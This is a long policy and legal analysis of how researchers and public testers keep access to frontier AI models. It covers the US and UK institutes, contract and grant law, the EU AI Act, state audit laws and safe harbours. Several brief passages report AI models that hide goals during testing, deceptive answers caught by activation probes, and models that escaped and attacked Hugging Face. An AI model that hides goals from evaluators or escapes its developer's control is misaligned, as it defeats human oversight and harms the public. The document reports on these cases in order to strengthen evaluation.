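Access had already become uneven, since the institute was among the foreign organisations without Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that it still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. If the official was right about the policy, US testers had presumably finished testing Astra first.

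Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The British government played down the effect and said the institute continued to work closely with both companies and with Washington.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the hold, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute would be able to test leading models before release. He credited conversations between ministers and technology executives around a recent summit with King Charles III, and the Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change.

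Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was. He replied that a country using technology it doesn't control has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models. If the hold covered the models launched on 22 September, the reversal came too late for the institute to test them before release.

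## What survives a change of government

The United Kingdom and the United States each set up a public institute to test AI models in November 2023, and both countries changed government within the next fifteen months. Both institutes survived and kept receiving models before release, although no law required developers to share them.

### The US institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in response to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It placed the institute inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it.

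In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release and suggest safety improvements to the companies (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The memorandums were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Sam Altman had already announced that the institute would get early access to OpenAI's next model (The Decoder, *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*), so OpenAI's memorandum mostly put an existing offer in writing.

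President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation didn't end the institute, which Commerce had created and could keep. In February, Fortune (2025) discussed the possibility that the administration would gut it, but noted that Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. But he kept the voluntary agreements with developers among the centre's tasks, and a month later its staff were testing ChatGPT Agent.

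By May 2026 the government had renegotiated its existing agreements, which MeriTalk identifies as those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. That month CAISI also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and that developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings. The government's testers seem to have kept or deepened their access while their work moved towards national security.

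The public has lost more than the testers have. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). Congress had begun asking why in August. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

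The centre has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change probably stems from Trump's September directive that agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could soften findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring more money to the centre, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's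 budget.

Outside organisations that work with NIST had to accept new terms too. ANSI (2026) reports that NIST expanded and renamed its consortium on AI measurement in May 2026. Existing members didn't have to reapply, but according to NIST they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

Members join through a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partner. CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for testing confidential models and data (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). A research group working with the centre might well be offered a similar agreement. Standard CRADA forms commonly let either party leave with one or two months' notice.

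### The bills to put the centre into law

Congress has never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The administration could therefore probably close it as easily as it renamed it. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the main House bill, said it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported him.

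Support from both parties hasn't yet produced a law. A Senate bill cleared committee in 2024 but went no further, and four senators introduced a new version in February 2026 (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, which would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

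By mid-September none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner, was rewriting their separate bill on frontier AI safety and might proceed without him. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new members take their seats in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

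If passed, the bill would protect the centre from being abolished by memo, but its testers might still depend on each developer's consent for access to models. The centre would develop voluntary standards and evaluate AI systems, which doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hand over a model. The bill would authorise $20 million, but Congress would still decide each year how much to appropriate.

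### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academic researchers computing power, data and access to AI models. Executive Order 14110 required the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot, which opened in January 2024 and was meant to run for two years. Federal agencies supplied much of the computing power and companies donated the rest. OpenAI, for example, offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, and Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers working on climate projects.

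NSF kept the pilot running after Trump revoked the order. It probably helped that in 2020 Congress had created, with bipartisan support, a task force to design such a resource, and that the AI Action Plan endorsed the idea in July 2025. NSF then invited proposals for an operations centre to succeed the pilot.

In spring 2025 the same agency cancelled more than a thousand research grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. A researcher could therefore have kept a NAIRR allocation but lost the grant that paid the person using it.

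The bill to put NAIRR into law was stuck in committee from March 2025 until June 2026, when the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. Obernolte, its sponsor, told the committee he feared that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only behind closed doors at large companies. A statute could secure the public computers and a budget line, but it could not make OpenAI renew a donation, so the part of NAIRR closest to special access would remain the least secure.

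### The UK institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, and Labour inherited it after winning the election of 4 July 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet two weeks before the vote, after the institute had tested it. That autumn, under Labour, the institute and its US counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version.

Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law. Instead, the government signed voluntary memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, neither of which is legally binding. The institute remains part of the technology department and has no statute of its own.

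In February 2025 the government renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Fortune reports, said it would no longer work on bias or AI-fuelled disinformation. The same government made this change about seven months after the election. A partner working on bias would have lost out even though the institute survived, because its survival protected only work on the subjects it kept.

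Labour was less willing to keep the previous government's promises of computing power. In August 2024 it shelved £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, Britain's rough equivalent of NAIRR. Ministers said the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting money aside. The university had reportedly already spent £31 million on a building for the machine. In June 2025, ten months after shelving the project, the Labour government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer at Edinburgh.

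### When an agency ends an agreement

In these cases goodwill protected access better than any document did. Goodwill can't be enforced, so it matters how well the documents would have held up in court.

A new administration might close a programme eight months into a university laboratory's two-year agreement to test restricted models on a US agency's computers. To claim for breach, the laboratory would have to show that it has a contract with the United States. This requires that both sides intended to be bound, that each gave something of value, and that the official who signed had actual rather than apparent authority to commit the government. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance v. Merrill* (1947) that people who deal with the government bear the risk of an official exceeding his powers. A research manager's letter may therefore not bind the government, so the laboratory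 should ask for the signature of a contracting or agreements officer.

A memorandum that disclaims legal effect does not legally protect access after a change of government, so a laboratory should check for such a disclaimer before reading the access terms.

### Termination for convenience

If the agency had hired the laboratory to do the testing, their agreement would be a procurement contract, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires a termination for convenience clause in most of those. Leaving the clause out would give the laboratory little protection. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), the court read the clause into a housing contractor's agreement that lacked it, because the regulations had required it.

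After such a termination the agency pays for work done, a reasonable profit on that work, and the costs of winding up. It doesn't pay the profit the laboratory expected from the remaining sixteen months, and it doesn't have to restore access. The laboratory can challenge the decision by proving bad faith, but courts presume that officials act in good faith, and a change of priorities after an election doesn't count as bad faith.

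Grants have worked differently, because they support the recipient's own research and federal rules list the grounds for ending them. One ground is that an award no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities", which gives a new administration wide scope to end grants. In August 2025 Trump ordered agencies to add termination-for-convenience clauses to grants as well. A laboratory negotiating a grant now should assume the agency will ask for the clause, and can try to get a long notice period and funding to finish experiments in return.

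### Sovereign acts and *Winstar*

The government sometimes changes the law in a way that makes it impossible to keep its own contracts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man had bought silk from the army's Ordnance Department, which agreed to ship it promptly. The federal railroad administration then banned silk from freight trains, and the silk arrived late, after its price had fallen. The Supreme Court refused him damages because, under the sovereign acts doctrine, the United States as a contractor is not liable for its "public and general" acts as a sovereign.

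If Commerce imposed a general rule against foreign access to certain models and the agency closed the laboratory's accounts to comply, the agency would have this defence. A letter to a single developer, like Lutnick's in June 2026, is harder to call general. But in *Conner Bros. Construction v. Geren* (2008) an appeals court applied the doctrine when the Army shut a builder out of one compound for several weeks while its troops prepared for Afghanistan. The Army's reason was unrelated to escaping the contract, and Commerce could say the same about a letter sent for national security.

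The main case on the other side is *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones. In exchange, the buyers could count an accounting item called goodwill towards the capital they were legally required to hold. When Congress ended this treatment in 1989, many of the banks fell short of the requirements, and regulators seized several. The government argued that it could not have promised to leave banking law unchanged. Courts do assume that a contract leaves the government free to change the law, unless the government gave up that power in unmistakable terms.

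The Supreme Court held the government liable by seven votes to two. Justice Souter explained in the lead opinion that regulators had promised to bear the loss if the law changed, not to keep the law as it was, so Congress could still legislate but the Treasury had to pay. He also thought the sovereign acts defence was weak where a law mainly affects the government's own contracts. No single opinion had a majority for all its reasoning, so lawyers still argue about how broadly the case applies.

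The wording of the agreement affects how well the laboratory is protected. If the agency promises that "access will continue for two years whatever the law", a court will probably refuse to enforce that promise against a new law. A promise that "the agency will pay the laboratory's listed costs if a change of law or policy ends access" is close to what the banks had.

The banks' later cases also suggest what losses the laboratory could prove. Glendale Federal, one of the three banks in *Winstar*, won about $909 million at trial in 1999. The appeals court threw out the award as too speculative, and the bank ended up with about $381 million for losses it had suffered by relying on the deal. The last appeal was in 2004, fourteen years after the bank sued. The laboratory could likewise show what it had paid for staff and equipment.

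### Reliance interests

A laboratory without a contract may still be able to challenge how the agency reached its decision. In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Trump administration had acted arbitrarily in ending DACA, a policy that let about 700,000 people who had arrived in the United States as children stay and work. One reason was that officials had ignored what people had done in the belief that the policy would continue, such as enrolling in degrees, starting businesses or buying homes.

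The government had argued that nobody should rely on a permission that created no rights and lasted two years at a time. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that these limits might weaken the case for protecting people who had relied on it, but said officials had to weigh that reliance before ending the permission. This helps researchers, whose access also tends to come in short renewable terms with a disclaimer.

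The laboratory would benefit from writing to the agency before any decision to record how it relies on the access, listing the people it has hired, the equipment it has bought and the doctoral theses that need the access. If the agency ignores the letter, a court may set the decision aside. The agency can then make the same decision again with better reasons, so the laboratory might gain a few months, which could be enough to finish a study.

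Even then, the agency may be able to argue that courts cannot review its decision. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Indian Health Service had closed a treatment programme for disabled children that it paid for out of its general budget. The Supreme Court held that courts could not review how an agency divides up such a lump sum. An access programme that Congress has never mentioned looks a lot like that one. The laboratory would have to argue that the programme, like DACA, gave identifiable people a benefit through a formal policy. It isn't clear which precedent a court would follow.

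### Where terminated grantees can sue

Until 2025, researchers who lost grants often asked a federal district court, the ordinary trial court, to restore them. In April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court blocked an order restoring teacher-training grants. The majority thought the government was likely to show that the case was in effect a suit to enforce a contractual duty to pay money. Such suits belong in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court.

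In August the Supreme Court split its ruling in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, a dispute over some $783 million of medical research grants. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on both parts. The Court held that researchers could challenge the agency's internal guidance in a district court, but that claims about the terminated grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Both were emergency orders issued before a full hearing, though the justices expect lower courts to follow them in similar cases.

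The Court of Federal Claims can award money, but with narrow exceptions it can't order an agency to reinstate a grant or reopen an account. A grantee who wins could expect to recover allowable costs that the agency refused to reimburse. The court is unlikely to compensate a grantee for a delayed career or a later grant that never came, because such losses are too remote or uncertain. Its judges have also disagreed about whether grants are contracts.

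A laboratory can't simply sue in both courts, because the Court of Federal Claims must dismiss a claim if the laboratory already has a case on the same facts in another court. If it chooses the wrong court, its access may run out in the time it loses.

A laboratory whose agreement covers access but no money is worse off. A district judge may treat its suit as a contract claim and dismiss it, and the Court of Federal Claims may then find that the government never agreed to pay damages for a breach. A mushroom company lost on that second ground in *Rick's Mushroom Service v. United States* (2008), over an agreement to share the cost of a waste facility. Even a modest payment stated in the agreement would help the laboratory get its case heard in the Court of Federal Claims.

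### The British rule against binding discretion

A British public body can't contract away a discretion that Parliament has given it. The classic example for contracts with the Crown is a 1921 case about a Swedish ship, the *Amphitrite*. During the First World War, British officials in Stockholm promised its owners in writing that the ship could leave Britain again if it brought mostly approved cargo. It made one voyage on those terms, but on the second the authorities refused to let it leave. The judge held that the government could not use a contract to restrict its future freedom to act in matters concerning the welfare of the state.

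Ordinary commercial contracts still bind the Crown, and courts have been wary of reading the case too broadly. If a department buys computing time for a laboratory and cancels without using a termination clause, it owes damages like any other customer. A minister's promise to keep sharing restricted models despite a security warning looks much more like the promise to the ship's owners. The laboratory is again safest with a contract for something commercial, such as paid computing time or a cancellation fee, that leaves the minister free to decide about security. Parliament can override either kind of contract, because no Parliament can bind its successors.

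### Legitimate expectation

British courts will sometimes hold a public body to a promise that isn't a contract. A health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, and a few other patients that a particular house would be their home for life. When the authority decided to close the house, the Court of Appeal ruled that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power (*R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan*, 1999). The promise was clear, the authority had made it to a handful of named people, and the consequences of keeping it were mainly financial.

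Such promises are rare. In 2008, in *R (Bhatt Murphy) v Independent Assessor*, the same court ruled against people affected by the Home Secretary's abolition of a scheme of discretionary payments to victims of wrongful conviction. Lord Justice Laws explained that government has to be free to change its policies, and that running a scheme for years doesn't amount to a promise to keep it. Someone the authority has specifically encouraged to expect consultation may at least be entitled to be consulted.

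A general announcement of computing power for British researchers, like the Conservatives' in 2023, would be too general to create a legitimate expectation. A letter telling one laboratory that its access will last until a stated date would have a better chance, especially if the laboratory had already hired staff because of it. Even then, the minister could cite national security, on which judges are reluctant to second-guess ministers. If the laboratory won, the court would normally require a fresh decision, or occasionally order the government to keep the promise. Breaking a legitimate expectation does not in itself give rise to damages in Britain, whereas in the United States money is the more likely remedy.

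### Which instrument holds best

The table ranks the instruments by how well they protect continued access under US law. The order is much the same in Britain.

| Instrument | How a new government ends it | Money if access stops |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Passes another statute, or withholds funds and staff | Only if the statute requires payment |
| Regulation | Publishes a proposal, takes comments and gives reasons | Normally none |
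| Contract | Uses the termination clause | Work done and winding-up costs, or any sum the parties agreed |
| Grant | Cites changed priorities or a termination clause | Allowable costs already incurred |
| Memorandum | Stops cooperating | None |

A statute is the strongest protection because a new administration can't repeal it alone. But the statute has to entitle outside researchers to access, because a law that only establishes a testing centre doesn't protect them. Officials can also withhold resources from a programme they can't abolish. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which Congress had recognised in a statute, without first getting Congress to repeal that statute.

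A regulation gives researchers time after a change of government, since repealing it usually takes months and the agency has to defend its reasons in court. A rule issued shortly before the change is an exception, because the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel recent rules by simple majority with the president's signature. Researchers therefore have reason to press for an access rule early in a president's term.

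Contracts and grants offer more similar protection than their ranking suggests, because the government can usually end either when its priorities change. Contracts rank higher because the parties can negotiate notice, a minimum term and a termination payment. Memorandums rank last, yet both institutes kept getting models under them. A memorandum works for as long as both sides want it to. The hold on British testing in September 2026 came from a third party that had signed neither British memorandum.

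The order is different for money. A statute that says the government "shall pay" is the strongest promise, and a contract with an agreed sum comes next. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), health insurers had entered new markets because such a statute covered part of their losses. Congress later refused to provide the money, but the Supreme Court held that the government still owed the insurers about $12 billion in total.

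A laboratory negotiating with a public agency can ask for two promises in separate clauses. The first commits the agency to keep access to stated models open until a given date. The second commits it to pay listed costs if access stops for any reason, including a new law or policy. These might include salaries to the end of their terms and the expense of repeating the work on another model. A new government is more likely to honour the second clause, because it can pay and still end access. In the United States, the second clause needs a cap, and the agency should set the money aside at signing, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit funds that Congress hasn't yet provided.

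## Rights of access written into law

The AI laws passed so far mostly give rights of access to regulators or auditors, which does not protect researchers' access. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, examine a model. From 2028, an Illinois law will let auditors hired by developers see those developers' records. California and New York require developers to publish information about their safety work but not to let outsiders use their models.

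### The Commission's power to examine a model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's answers to earlier questions don't show whether it is obeying the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation of such a risk by sending the office a formal alert. The Commission then asks the developer for access, giving its reasons and a deadline. If the developer doesn't provide access, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

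These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Two weeks earlier, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that the Commission can demand API access, source code, weights, the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and alter the model's state as it runs, and any access the developer's own employees can get. The developer may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed and make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The access OpenAI gave its outside assessors in November was not as deep.

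Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain why evaluators need that depth. Laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden goals, but a model that hides a goal during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. They cite an experiment in which probes on a model's activations caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Running it required access to the model's internals. They looked most closely at seven laws and other governance documents, and none gave outside verifiers all the access that the rules seemed to presuppose. That assessment rests on their own judgement and was published in May, before the Commission's regulation. If the Commission uses its powers fully, its experts could run such probes.

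The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire signed agreements with OpenAI in November, so each might find it harder to win an appointment for the next year, though the regulation doesn't automatically exclude them.

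The right of access belongs to the Commission, so an expert can't start an evaluation or insist on continuing one once the Commission has what it needs. The Commission can also end an appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt, if the expert fails to protect confidential material, or if the developer proves clearly that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

So far the AI Office seems only to have asked questions. The European Commission's guidance on the August change calls informal compliance dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice". The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions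 were about independent external evaluations. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents, some of which it had learned about from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal proceedings might follow in December or January.

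It isn't clear whether the power covers a model the developer hasn't released. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists think it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the official is right, the Commission could examine the models that attacked Hugging Face. It might still have no right to see a model that stays inside the company, where Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise.

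The Commission can also take steps that could end a European researcher's access to a model. In an emergency it can keep a model off the market before finishing its investigation, and it can ask a developer to withdraw or recall one.

### What the Code of Practice gives evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives outside researchers more than the EU AI Act itself does. Signing is voluntary. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but that Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. The relevant article requires evaluation and adversarial testing but doesn't explicitly require outsiders to do it, so a company that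 hasn't signed the code could dispute her reading.

Signatories to the code commit to having qualified outside evaluators test a model before release. They can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, have security procedures in place, and agree to protect confidential information. A small university team may not meet the security requirement.

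Signatories promise that, after releasing a model, they will give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The last of these could be a helpful-only model, which a team would otherwise have to negotiate for. Developers must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and may set different criteria for each kind of access.

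The code also protects the evaluators who get this access. The developer may not train on their tests without permission, and may not retaliate, legally or technically, because of their testing or their findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out five conditions. Evaluators must:

- not deliberately disrupt the service without permission;
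- not deliberately misuse confidential user data, and delete any they come across;
- not deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- not use findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the developer's published procedure for reporting flaws.

That procedure can't let the developer delay publication for more than 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would, for example, materially increase the danger. This is better than the term in OpenAI's published contract extracts, which required written approval but set no deadline for giving it.

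The code sets no minimum term for access after release, and its promise covers only models on the market, so it ends when the developer retires a model. The code also doesn't define "adequate number", and a developer could probably meet that requirement with a few familiar partners. Someone who tests a model through an ordinary account, without being chosen as an evaluator, can't be sure that the ban on retaliation applies to them.

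An evaluator can't enforce the code in court as a contract, because the developer made its promises under an arrangement with the Commission. The AI Office can take a broken commitment into account when it assesses compliance. Developers must either describe the access they gave in a report to the office or have the evaluators send that information to the office directly. The developer chooses which, so an evaluator who wants to tell the office about a short test or a heavily filtered model should ask for direct reporting in its agreement.

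The AI Office may not have the staff to follow up many such reports. When the code came out in July 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They pointed out that the UK's institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited better.

### Audit laws in the American states

Illinois is the only state with a law requiring developers to hire outside auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, applies to large frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models. Each must pay an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and internal controls, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

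The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes under the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that payment can't depend on the result. The Act comes closer than any other American law to a right of access. But the auditor is checking whether the developer kept its own safety rules, and may be able to do that from test records and interviews, so the developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need to use the model.

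If the developer holds records back, the auditor can't sue under the Act. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York both expressly bar private lawsuits, and California leaves civil penalties to its attorney general. In practice, the auditor can report that it couldn't complete the audit, or resign, and the developer can hire someone else the following year. DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to an unredacted audit report, so the state may also struggle to notice a problem. Developers must keep the unredacted reports while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators may be able to get them later by other legal means.

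Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). This may help auditors, who often can't tell what is missing from the files they receive.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risk. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Seth and Sankarapu note that the new law kept the old bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped its independent checks. They also say it dropped civil penalties, but the attorney general can still seek them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't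 require audits either.

Two other California measures of 2026 concern auditors. In the drafts that legislators debated, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, and SB 813 would officially recognize independent bodies that developers could voluntarily use to verify their models. Both might make it harder for a developer to dismiss an evaluator as unqualified, but neither draft would require developers to give evaluators access.

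Federal pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, could remove even the Illinois audit. Congress has considered it several times, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so for now the threat depends on the courts or Congress. According to DLA Piper, independent audits are also under consideration in the draft Great American AI Act. A federal audit rule might leave the Illinois one in place or replace it with a weaker one, depending on what the bill says about state law.

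An auditor can help protect its access by writing the access terms into its contract in full. If the contract promises only "the access required by Illinois law" and a court strikes that law down, the auditor may have nothing to enforce.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

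The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and gives auditors no right to see anything in particular. It could still help evaluators obtain access, and OpenAI has cited it to support its November agreements. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, might also treat a broken public promise as deception. But the agency would decide whether to act, and the result would probably be a penalty or a settlement long after the evaluator needed the model.

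| Instrument | Who gets access | To what | Who can enforce it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its appointed experts | Up to everything employees can reach | The Commission, with fines | The Commission stops, or EU lawmakers amend the Act |
| EU code of practice | Evaluators the developer selects | Released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards | The AI Office, indirectly | The developer leaves the code or retires the model |
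| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The state attorney general | The developer changes auditor, or federal law overrides the Act |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Published information only | The state attorney general | Repeal or federal pre-emption |
| White House Accord | An auditor the company chooses | Unspecified | Nobody | The company stops complying |

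### Safe harbours for good-faith research

A safe harbour protects people from punishment if they keep to set conditions. It can stop a developer from withdrawing a researcher's access to a restricted model because the developer dislikes the research, but it doesn't grant access. Security researchers have had similar protection for years, since many companies promise not to sue people who find flaws in their software and report them responsibly.

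Shayne Longpre, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues proposed extending this to AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). More than 100 researchers signed an open letter in support. One case that worried them was Midjourney's ban of Reid Southen, a film concept artist who had shown that the image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

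The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. Under the legal part, a developer promises not to sue researchers who test its model in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Without that promise, a researcher who breaks the terms of service might be sued for breach of contract or under computer misuse law. Under the technical part, developers would let an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers to decide whose accounts should stay open, or would at least explain suspensions and hear appeals. The technical part matters more to most researchers, since developers close accounts far more often than they sue.

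OpenAI adopted part of the idea after seeing an early draft, extending its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty schemes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its clients can adopt. The idea has been adopted most widely through the EU code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have accepted the code's ban on technical retaliation, but it covers only evaluators they have chosen. Longpre and his colleagues wanted someone other than the developer to do the vetting, and no large developer appears to have agreed to that.

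The main objection to a safe harbour is that bad actors would use it too. Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen can claim to be a researcher and send the same prompts a researcher would. The reply is that protection depends on conduct. A person who keeps a dangerous answer and reports nothing has broken the conditions, so the developer can still sue them or call the police. A safe harbour also doesn't make the model answer, because the developer's classifiers stay on.

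Judging good faith afterwards works well for legal protection, where a court or company can examine what the user did. It works less well for protecting accounts from suspension, because the user may already have the restricted answer by the time anyone reviews the case. A reasonable compromise would let the developer suspend an account at once, then require a quick review by someone outside the team that suspended it. In biology, the protection could cover showing that a safeguard fails, but not repeated attempts to extract the information it blocks.

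A developer's promise binds only that developer. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. It isn't clear whether testing a model for bias or deception counts as security research. A state prosecutor could still bring charges, and another company whose systems the test touched could still sue.

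### Two evaluators lose the same model

Suppose on 1 March 2027 a developer that has signed the code closes two accounts in Europe. One belongs to a university team that has been testing the helpful-only version of a released model under the code. The other belongs to an expert the Commission appointed to evaluate the same model under Article 92. The developer tells both that it is reviewing its security.

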